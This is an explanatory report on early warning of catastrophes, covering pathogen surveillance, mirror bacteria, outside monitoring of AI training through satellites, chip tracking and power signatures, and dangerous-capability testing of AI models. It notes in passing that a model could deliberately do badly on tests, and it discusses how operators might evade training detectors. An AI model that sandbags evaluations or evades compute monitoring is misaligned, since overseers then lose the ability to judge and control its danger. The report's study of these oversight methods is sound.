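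Suppose a laboratory reads 10 billion fragments a week and needs 100 from the new virus to raise an alarm. At the high end of the range, it would get them when about 0.04% of people had caught the virus that week. At the low end, it would not get them until 26% had, when the alarm would be useless. Grimm and colleagues attribute much of the variation to differences in sewer systems and laboratory methods, so choosing the right sites and methods could matter more than buying extra sequencing.

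Laboratories can also use molecular probes to pick out fragments from chosen viruses. In two of the studies, this cut the predicted cost by a factor of 24 to 29 when the goal was to detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 before it had infected 0.01% of people. But the probes may reduce the chance of finding a virus they weren't designed for. The 0.01% figure is therefore a target for a fairly familiar virus, and it would be a mistake to expect the same performance with an entirely new one.

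#### What earlier detection gains

Suppose that infections double every five days, and that a sequencing programme notices the outbreak when 0.1% of people have caught the virus, while doctors would have noticed at 1%. The outbreak has to grow tenfold between those two points:

time gained = 5 days × log₂(1% ÷ 0.1%) = 5 × 3.32 ≈ 17 days

In a city of ten million, the alarm would come at 10,000 infections instead of 100,000. Delays quickly reduce this advantage. If a sample takes a week to collect, sequence and analyse, infections will have grown by a factor of 2.6 before the result is available.

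False alarms could use up the remaining time. *Unveiling the global urban virome through wastewater metagenomics*, a study of sewage from 62 cities, detected more than 2,500 viral species. *Revealing the hidden burden*, a 2026 review, notes that nobody knows whether many of the newly found viruses cause disease, so an unfamiliar sequence is weak evidence of danger. Steady growth is much better evidence, but watching a virus double three times takes 15 of the 17 days.

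Seventeen days of warning could save many lives by letting hospitals prepare and people avoid one another sooner. That warning probably wouldn't stop a contagious virus that already had 10,000 carriers in one city. Sewage sequencing at these thresholds is better at limiting a catastrophe than preventing one, unless the outbreak starts in a monitored district and the alarm comes while nearly all the cases are still there.

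#### Travellers and current programmes

Sampling travellers can give a country warning of an outbreak abroad. Since 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has asked arriving international passengers to volunteer nasal swabs, and it also tests waste water from aircraft. Laboratories pool the swabs, test them and sequence the positive ones. In its first months, the programme found two Omicron subvariants of the COVID-19 virus before any other American laboratory reported them, one of them about six weeks earlier.

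If 0.1% of travellers carry a virus and the tests detect every infection, testing 1,000 travellers gives a 63% chance of finding at least one carrier, and testing about 3,000 gives a 95% chance. The Omicron subvariants were much easier to find than a new pathogen would be, because they were versions of a virus that everyone was already testing for.

The CDC's traveller programme was still running in 2025. SecureBio Detection, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, sequences sewage samples from several American cities to catch new pathogens before they spread widely, as SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes. A European Union law in force since January 2025 requires wider monitoring of sewage for health threats, though governments have until July 2027 to write it into national law. Most routine programmes still test mainly for known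 pathogens.

### When infection stays silent

Doctors notice an outbreak when enough people fall ill with something unusual. The longer the gap between infection and symptoms, the further the pathogen can spread before that happens. If infections double every five days, and doctors recognise the outbreak once 100 people have symptoms, the number already infected is:

infected = 100 × 2^(silent period ÷ 5 days)

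| Silent period | People infected when 100 have fallen ill |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 200 |
| 10 days | 400 |
| 30 days | 6,400 |
| 60 days | about 410,000 |

More attentive doctors would make little difference in the last row's scenario. Recognising the outbreak at 10 patients instead of 100 would still leave about 41,000 people infected. HIV is the best-known real case, though it spreads far more slowly. Infected people usually stay well for years, so the virus had probably been circulating in the United States for about a decade when doctors described the first AIDS cases in 1981.

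A pathogen can also stay hidden because it makes few people visibly ill. In 2022, doctors in New York State diagnosed polio in a young adult with paralysis. *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* assumes about one case of paralysis for every 2,000 infections among unvaccinated people. At that rate, 1,000 infections have a 61% chance of causing no paralysis. Sewage tests found the virus in several communities, but by October 2024 no second case of paralysis had appeared.

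Sewage can give the first warning too. Israel found poliovirus in its sewage in 2013 and London did in 2022, and both vaccinated children before anyone was known to be paralysed. Health agencies already had a specific test and a vaccine for polio, which they wouldn't have for a new pathogen. Sewage monitoring also helps only if infected people shed the pathogen while they have no symptoms, and in a form that reaches the drains.

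### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many biological molecules can come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

The scientists argued that such a bacterium could escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to respond to reversed ones. Viruses and other predators of bacteria would have the same problem. A mirror bacterium might still find enough food to grow, so it could spread through the environment with few natural enemies. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes the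 group as saying it could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species". A 299-page technical report set out the evidence.

Some of the signatories had an interest in the research going ahead, which makes their warning more credible. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, several of them acknowledge that free research has produced many unforeseen benefits, but ask colleagues not to pursue work that could lead to mirror bacteria. They thought building a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away.

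The American Association of Immunologists (2025) reported that Dr Perrin thought the warning gave too little attention to the immune system's ability to respond, the complexity of what makes a microbe dangerous, and the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria. Scientists can test parts of this disagreement, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, but nobody can test all of it without making the organism. The case for holding back doesn't require certainty, because giving up one line of research is a small loss compared with the harm described in the warning.

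Since then, the warning has gained wide support but little legal force. Participants at a 2025 conference on biotechnology at Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main public research funder added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found growing agreement among scientists but said more work was needed to secure commitments from governments.

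Mirror life should be easier to monitor now than later, because few laboratories have the necessary skills and nobody can yet make a mirror cell. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board warned that further progress could cut the cost and allow a wider range of people to try, according to BBC Science Focus. Deciding where research should stop is hard, because mirror molecules may make useful drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly, and some of the research that produces them would also bring a mirror cell closer.

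## Can dangerous AI development be seen from outside?

Training a leading AI model requires one of the most conspicuous industrial sites in the world, whereas a laboratory making a biological weapon can look like any other laboratory. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its parameters until it performs well. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips working together, sometimes for months.

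Those chips are scarce, a handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and outsiders can follow the supply of key components. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that in 2026 the American chip designer Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as China's Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

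The chips also use a lot of power. In March 2025, the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips and needed as much electricity as 250,000 households. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so modern AI data centres have rows of cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories.

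### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the computing capacity of a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The estimate shows how much outsiders can learn without anyone's permission, and how much they have to infer. In the shorter version of the report, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain the steps:

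1. Satellite images showed three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so its buildings probably didn't house powerful AI chips. That left four buildings.
2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, the researchers estimated how much heat the four buildings could get rid of, and so how much computing equipment they could run: up to 286 megawatts.
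3. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears over the fans, a sign that they were turning, suggested that three of the four buildings were working.
4. Nobody could see the chips. The researchers inferred the types from Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
5. They converted these into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. The result was 81,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000.

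Despite its wide range, the estimate would let a government judge whether Horinger rivals the largest American site, though not whether it complies with a limit of 100,000 chips. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of the range would be only about 12%, if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

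The images also showed construction well before the site began operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first working AI building to June 2025, twenty months later. The useful warning was shorter, because cleared land doesn't reveal what a building is for, but it was still far longer than nuclear inspectors can expect for a secret enrichment plant. The equipment now running at Horinger needs an estimated 170 megawatts, at least 1,700 times as much as a small centrifuge plant.

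#### Sites that nobody has measured

Horinger was easy to find because it was a public project that began with an official ceremony. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret. The database concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing capacity. But a monitor looking for a hidden project would have to search the capacity that the database doesn't cover.

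China's data centre capacity is particularly hard to measure. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the total differ by a factor of fifteen. Its own estimate, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's cooling model has done well where its researchers could check it. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where they obtained the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere fell between 77% and 118% of a reference figure. But most of these checks involved companies that weren't trying to mislead anyone, and the researchers tuned the model on some of the same data. The model can also fail badly when they misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling unit for another and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they recognised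 as unrealistic.

Companies' own statements cannot safely replace outside observation. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with public announcements for two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and found inconsistencies at both. Permits also help, but companies' plans change after filing. The best estimates therefore combine several independent sources. Epoch AI used six for one site in Texas.

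### Tracking chips

Tracking chips is another way to find computing power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so it already has a reason to track them. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, August 2025) relayed a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to end up in China.

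*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows the true number, because investigators know only about the smuggling they have caught. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is another opportunity to divert it.

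Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had compared ways of checking where exported chips are. Only two met his team's standards for accuracy and security: physical inspection, and timing a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. Timing works because signals can't travel faster than light. In optical fibre they cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since network delays could also explain it.

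In more than 10 million scenarios that Feldgoise's team simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. He still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results, and says signal timing has serious limitations.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips. In March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. In mid-November, the Senate was considering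 adding the bill to its annual defence legislation.

### Declaring sites and training runs

A chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. Most proposals therefore add declarations, as nuclear safeguards do. Operators would list their large sites and the chips in them, and give notice of any training run above a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act already puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An American rule set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations from October 2023 until January 2025. These thresholds become less useful as developers learn to do more with less computation.

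*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. One possible check is to compare declared chips with sales records, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's plutonium with its books. Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium powder because inspectors can count them one by one. But many chips were sold before anyone kept a register, and some have already disappeared into the black market.

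Inspectors could check a site's declaration without looking at every chip. If a site declared 100,000 chips and 1% were missing, checking for 300 of them at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But this only tests the declared list, and finding undeclared sites would need some other method.

Another proposal is to build a protected meter into the chip to count its operations. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms of this general kind by how close they were to use, and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. Protected meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter.

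### Detecting training from power use

A power meter outside the chips could be ready sooner, and inspectors wouldn't have to trust the operator's hardware. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study had measured the false alarm rate of power-based detection. Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimated this rate for one method, using simulated data.

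The method relies on a steady rhythm in power use during training. When thousands of chips train one model, they all compute for a moment, stop to exchange results, then compute again, so power use rises and falls roughly once a second. A site that only answers users' requests (inference) handles a constantly changing mix of jobs, so its power use should have no single steady rhythm.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one and hardware slows down and recovers. A test for one fixed frequency therefore loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a frequency as it moves. They divided five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measured how strong each frequency was in each frame. A computer then searched for the path through the frames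 with the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − total size of its jumps) ÷ number of frames

The strength at each point is the logarithm of how far that frequency stands above the typical level in its frame. Random fluctuations may be strong in one frame, but a path that jumps between them loses points. Training produces a strong signal whose frequency changes slowly, so its path scores well.

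The researchers simulated 200 recordings of sites running a large training job and 200 of sites running inference, all with smaller training jobs in the background. They set the alarm so that 1% of the inference recordings would trigger it. When operators made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected every large training run if the rhythm was fairly steady, and 96% when it drifted most. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

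A simple meter will do, but it needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

#### From five minutes to a whole day

With a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording, and 288 recordings a day, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results into a running test of each site, which raises an alarm only when the evidence has built up. They designed it for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In a simulated day, 3 of 2,000 honest sites set it off.

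If 1,000 honest sites had meters, only one or two should set off a false alarm, few enough for inspectors to visit. A determined operator can lower the detection rate, but the simulations and small-scale experiments suggest this would be expensive.

The main weakness is that all the power recordings were simulated. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements of data centres, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. The false alarm rate depends directly on the inference part, so if real inference is more rhythmic than the simulated version, honest operators will trigger far more alarms. False alarms at a real site could also have a persistent cause, such as equipment with a regular cycle, in which case watching for longer would make them more likely.

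Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Using the chips' own readings of power, temperature and activity, they identified with 98.2% accuracy whether a job was training, and mistook about 3% of the other jobs for training. This makes it more believable that training has a recognisable signature, but the readings came from inside the chips, where an operator might tamper with them. The study doesn't show that a meter on the building's power supply would work as well.

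#### How much computation was it?

A compute threshold also requires inspectors to know how large a training run is. A second paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), found that power readings alone are poor evidence of a run's size.

The energy needed for one operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the numbers involved and the chip's voltage. Suppose the declared work could have used anywhere between 80 and 120 units of energy, and the meter shows 120. That reading is consistent with no undeclared work, or with up to 40 units' worth.

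The researchers summarised the uncertainty in one number:

β = most undeclared computation the readings cannot rule out ÷ most computation the machine could do

On Nvidia A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the readings couldn't rule out undeclared work exceeding the machine's entire capacity. (β can exceed 1 because capacity refers to the declared type of arithmetic, and chips do some other types faster.) The 1.16 figure is a deliberately cautious upper limit, but the researchers also found that at least 0.41 was achievable. Much tighter restrictions, including letting inspectors rerun the declared work and compare the results, reduced β to 0.059.

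Even 5.9% is a lot of computation at a large site. Epoch AI's figures imply that the equipment at Horinger could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at full speed. If the A100 result applied there, about 8 × 10²⁵ operations could go unexplained, eight times the European threshold. A power meter therefore looks promising for detecting training at a site that has declared none, but much less useful for checking that a permitted training run stayed within a limit.

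### Why research is harder to watch

Governments that wanted to stop AI from advancing would have to restrict research as well as large training runs, because better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how they could check that nobody was breaking such a rule. The paper, from June 2026, lists 28 possible mechanisms in four groups:

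| Purpose | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants |
| Monitoring known AI developers | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance registration of research plans |
| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Review of training methods and data |
| Preventing the spread of methods and models | 3 | Keeping algorithms and data from spreading |

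The list is a starting point. Scher ranked the mechanisms by informal judgement and tested none of them. Five of them aren't verification in the usual sense, but Scher counts them as useful for building confidence.

Research is harder to monitor than hardware mainly because it can be done on such a small scale. Scher cites a study of the improvements in method behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these improvements with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Horinger has about 10,000 times as much. Eight chips can fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

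Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to know whether an idea will improve a leading model eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. This helps monitoring only partly, because by then the idea already exists, and the large test might need only a short period of computing at a site with a legitimate purpose.

#### People as a source of warning

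With so little hardware to look for, monitoring depends heavily on information from people. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects and suggests rewards, anonymity and asylum for their families. A possible model is the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants. The same treaty lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

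Insiders have exposed secret programmes before, though it took seventeen years for a defector to reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Projects with more people are more likely to be exposed. If each member of a secret project had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 100 members would have an 87% chance of exposure within the year, and one with 10 members would have an 18% chance. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, which is few enough for governments to keep track of. If AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and the AI systems won't report it. But governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could decently monitor people.

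The mechanisms for known developers would reveal more, but they are very intrusive. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978, which is a precedent for full-time auditors at AI companies. But an auditor, or an automated system that read all of a company's code, would have access to its most valuable secrets. Scher suggests that such a system could be limited to reporting whether it had found a violation. Inspectors would then need a way to check that it had read everything and that nobody had manipulated it.

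### How distrust can feed on itself

The obstacle is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, in which the access that proves compliance also exposes secrets. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that with AI this problem can get worse as each side responds to it. He considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare all training runs above a threshold in advance.

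In his account, each country restricts the monitoring data it hands over because it fears the other will use it to spy. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement cite to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because better analysis makes harmless-looking data more revealing. A series of reports on chip use might disclose how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A country also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from data the other side has stored.

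Power meter readings that reveal a training run would probably also reveal when it started, how often it broke down and how long it lasted. A meter that analysed its own readings and released only an alarm would reveal much less, but the host would have to trust the meter and the inspectors would have to trust its analysis.

Daley calls his first remedy "filterability". Monitors should use technical means to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the host should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of that other information in six limited tasks. It is unknown whether this would work across a whole agreement, against a government's intelligence services.

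The other remedy is meant to reduce doubt about whether verification can work. Before negotiating positions harden, experts from both sides would test the proposed methods against agreed scenarios, disclose who funded the work, have others repeat it and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel trusted by both governments would handle the sensitive parts. Opponents would then find it harder to present every imaginable form of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. Scientists did something similar for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

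He expects these measures only to slow the cycle. He also assumes that both countries would rather have warning than secrecy, but accepts that a country confident of a lasting lead might refuse.

The argument is plausible, but governments have not negotiated an agreement like this, so there is no direct evidence that the cycle would take hold. It may also run in reverse, as it did in the missile talks of the 1980s, when the United States dropped its demand to inspect any site because it would have had to accept the same inspections. Demands for access may stay moderate when each side must accept whatever it asks of the other. That is more likely between two countries with comparable AI industries than between a leader and a country far behind.

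Daley also warns that detecting a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". Monitoring therefore has to detect such runs during training, and the two sides have to agree beforehand how to respond, for example with extra inspections or the loss of market access.

### What the finished model can do

Even if all of this worked, and outsiders knew where every large cluster was, when it was training and roughly how much computation it had used, they wouldn't know whether the resulting model was dangerous. Power use would follow much the same pattern whether the model was learning to translate documents or to break into computer networks. Satellite images often don't even show which company is using a data centre.

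The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to its ability, which is why the European Union presumes that models above its threshold have "high impact capabilities". The presumption can be wrong in either direction. Daley also notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain new abilities from extra computation while in use, without a new training run. He therefore describes training compute as a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability. Someone has to get access to a model and test it to learn what it can do.

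## Can tests reveal a dangerous AI capability before it does harm?

AI companies usually test a leading model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Such tests start from a harm and work backwards:

1. The testers choose a harm, such as an epidemic started with an engineered virus.
2. They look for a task that someone would have to master first. An attacker would need to work out why a laboratory procedure had failed, for example.
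3. They set a threshold, such as solving these problems as often as an experienced biologist does.
4. They test the model, ideally giving it as much help as a determined attacker would, including tools, many attempts and extra training to stop it refusing.
5. The developer responds in the way it promised beforehand, perhaps with tighter security or a delayed release.

The task in step 2 is a precursor, and the threshold has to be set below the level at which the model can cause the harm, so that there is some lead time.

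Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an early policy of this kind in 2023. The company promised to repeat its tests each time training computation grew fourfold, and to apply stricter rules to models with certain dangerous abilities. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, found several weaknesses in the policy. It did not justify the figures in its definition of a catastrophe, which mentioned thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also considered each model separately, although several models might be dangerous together.

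Kasirzadeh also points out that passing a test doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because testers can try only a few of the possible ways to use it and may be less inventive than an attacker. A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it if prompted differently.

A developer can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be justified, but a threshold is a weak commitment if the company bound by it can revise it.

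### How late would the alarm be?

Because tests can miss abilities but rarely invent them, their results are best read as a minimum. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how far behind the truth that minimum might be. It has five variables:

- *y* is a level of danger, measured on a single scale.
- *y*ₜ is the level that AI has really reached at time *t*, which nobody can observe directly.
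- *ŷ* is the highest level that any test has detected so far.
- *y*\* is the threshold at which someone is supposed to act.
- *r*(*y*) is the sensitivity of the tests at level *y*. The higher it is, the more likely testers are to detect an ability at that level.

The model assumes no false alarms, so *ŷ* is never above *y*ₜ. The average gap between them is the bias, meaning how much the tests underestimate the danger. The lag is how long AI goes on improving after it crosses the threshold before a test detects the crossing. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level above the threshold, then:

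chance of having missed the crossing = e^(−*r* × (*y*ₜ − *y*\*))

In an example from Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI gains one level per time step. After AI crosses the threshold, thorough tests, with a sensitivity of 2, have an 86% chance of detecting this within one step, compared with 39% for weak tests, with a sensitivity of 0.5. The bias settles at about half a level for the thorough tests and two levels for the weak ones.

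They then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to write harder tests, so that sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6:

| | Thorough tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average lag, if anyone detects the crossing | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Chance that nobody has detected it by level 10 | Less than 0.01% | 8% |
| The same chance, if testing thins out above level 6 | 9% | 41% |

The last row is the most worrying because it describes what is likely to happen. Hard tests take longer to write, and companies racing to release a product first have little time for them. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests just beyond what current models can do, which help people see danger approaching, and tests for much more severe dangers, which limit the bias.

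Suppose that harm becomes possible at level 8 and each step takes six months. AI then takes 18 months to get from the threshold to the harmful level. Weak tests detect that AI has crossed the threshold nine months late on average, which leaves nine months to respond. If AI progress doubles in speed and the tests stay as sensitive as before, only four and a half months remain, so governments and companies would have to respond twice as fast.

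The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at two real sets of evaluations and concluded that inferring a sensitivity from either was too hard. Danger also probably doesn't lie on a single scale, and a model that deliberately did badly on tests would make them less sensitive as it became more dangerous.

### Do abilities arrive smoothly or in jumps?

Testing for dangerous abilities is much easier if abilities improve gradually. In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some don't. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, until the version with 13 billion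 parameters did much better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. If an answer counts only when every part of it is right, a steady improvement in each part looks like a sudden leap in the whole. Suppose that a task has ten steps and the model has the same chance of getting each one right:

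| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that an apparent jump in arithmetic performance as models grew became a smooth curve when answers could earn partial credit. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

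This explains the graphs well, but it is less reassuring about danger than it sounds, because many harmful tasks are all or nothing. Someone who gets nine out of ten steps right in making a weapon may still have nothing that works, so the harm can arrive suddenly even though the skill behind it grew slowly. Testers can still get warning by measuring the steps separately, provided they know in advance which steps matter.

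Later work has supported parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with gentler scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would master it without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That would cover one interval in Anthropic's original testing schedule, but not several years of progress.

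New AI capabilities still surprise developers. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation of its argument that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year since their book of that name, that the company had "stumbled upon" hacking ability comparable to a nation-state's in its Mythos model by March 2026. A surprise doesn't prove that an ability jumped, since the developer may have been measuring the wrong thing. If the surprise comes before release, testing has also partly succeeded, as it did later in 2026 when unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

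### Would people agree that the alarm had sounded?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that even clear warning signs wouldn't make people agree there was an emergency. He cited a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency. He argued that a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

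Yudkowsky thought that nothing would play this role for advanced AI. Experts often can't tell how close a breakthrough is, even when they are the ones making it. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew their own aeroplane two years later. Yudkowsky expected people to dismiss each new AI achievement as not the real thing, until it was too late.

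Governments can act quickly on measurements of a technological risk, as they did with the ozone hole, when they signed a treaty a little over two years after a British team published its measurements. But chemists already had a theory linking chlorofluorocarbons to ozone loss, and anyone with the right instrument could check that loss by measuring a single number. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting which AI test score would precede a loss of control.

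Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a partial remedy in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. They suggest asking experts which milestones AI would have to reach before some larger change, then drawing a map with arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary because reaching it would open several routes at once. This method would let people agree on the warning signs before anyone had a reason to explain them away.

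Listing important achievements in advance addresses one part of Yudkowsky's argument, because it is harder for experts to call an achievement unimportant once they have put it on the list. But the experts may list the wrong achievements, and people who agree on a sign may still disagree about whether it has appeared, which is roughly what happened at Anthropic in 2026.

### What current tests can detect

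#### Novices in a biology laboratory

Most tests of biological danger use questions put to a model, but Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well people did laboratory work with AI. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus, either with help from AI models or with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference.

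The trial is better evidence than a written test because people can know how to do the work and still fail at it, as Aum Shinrikyo did. The results show that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but a smaller effect that would still matter remains possible. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had roughly a one in four chance of showing a significant difference. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though even this gap could be due to chance.

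The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more or less from AI help. Its results came out in February 2026, about six months after the work finished, and developers had released better models by then. Careful experiments with people are almost always slow, so they work better as a check on other tests than as an early warning.

#### Whether a model is hiding something

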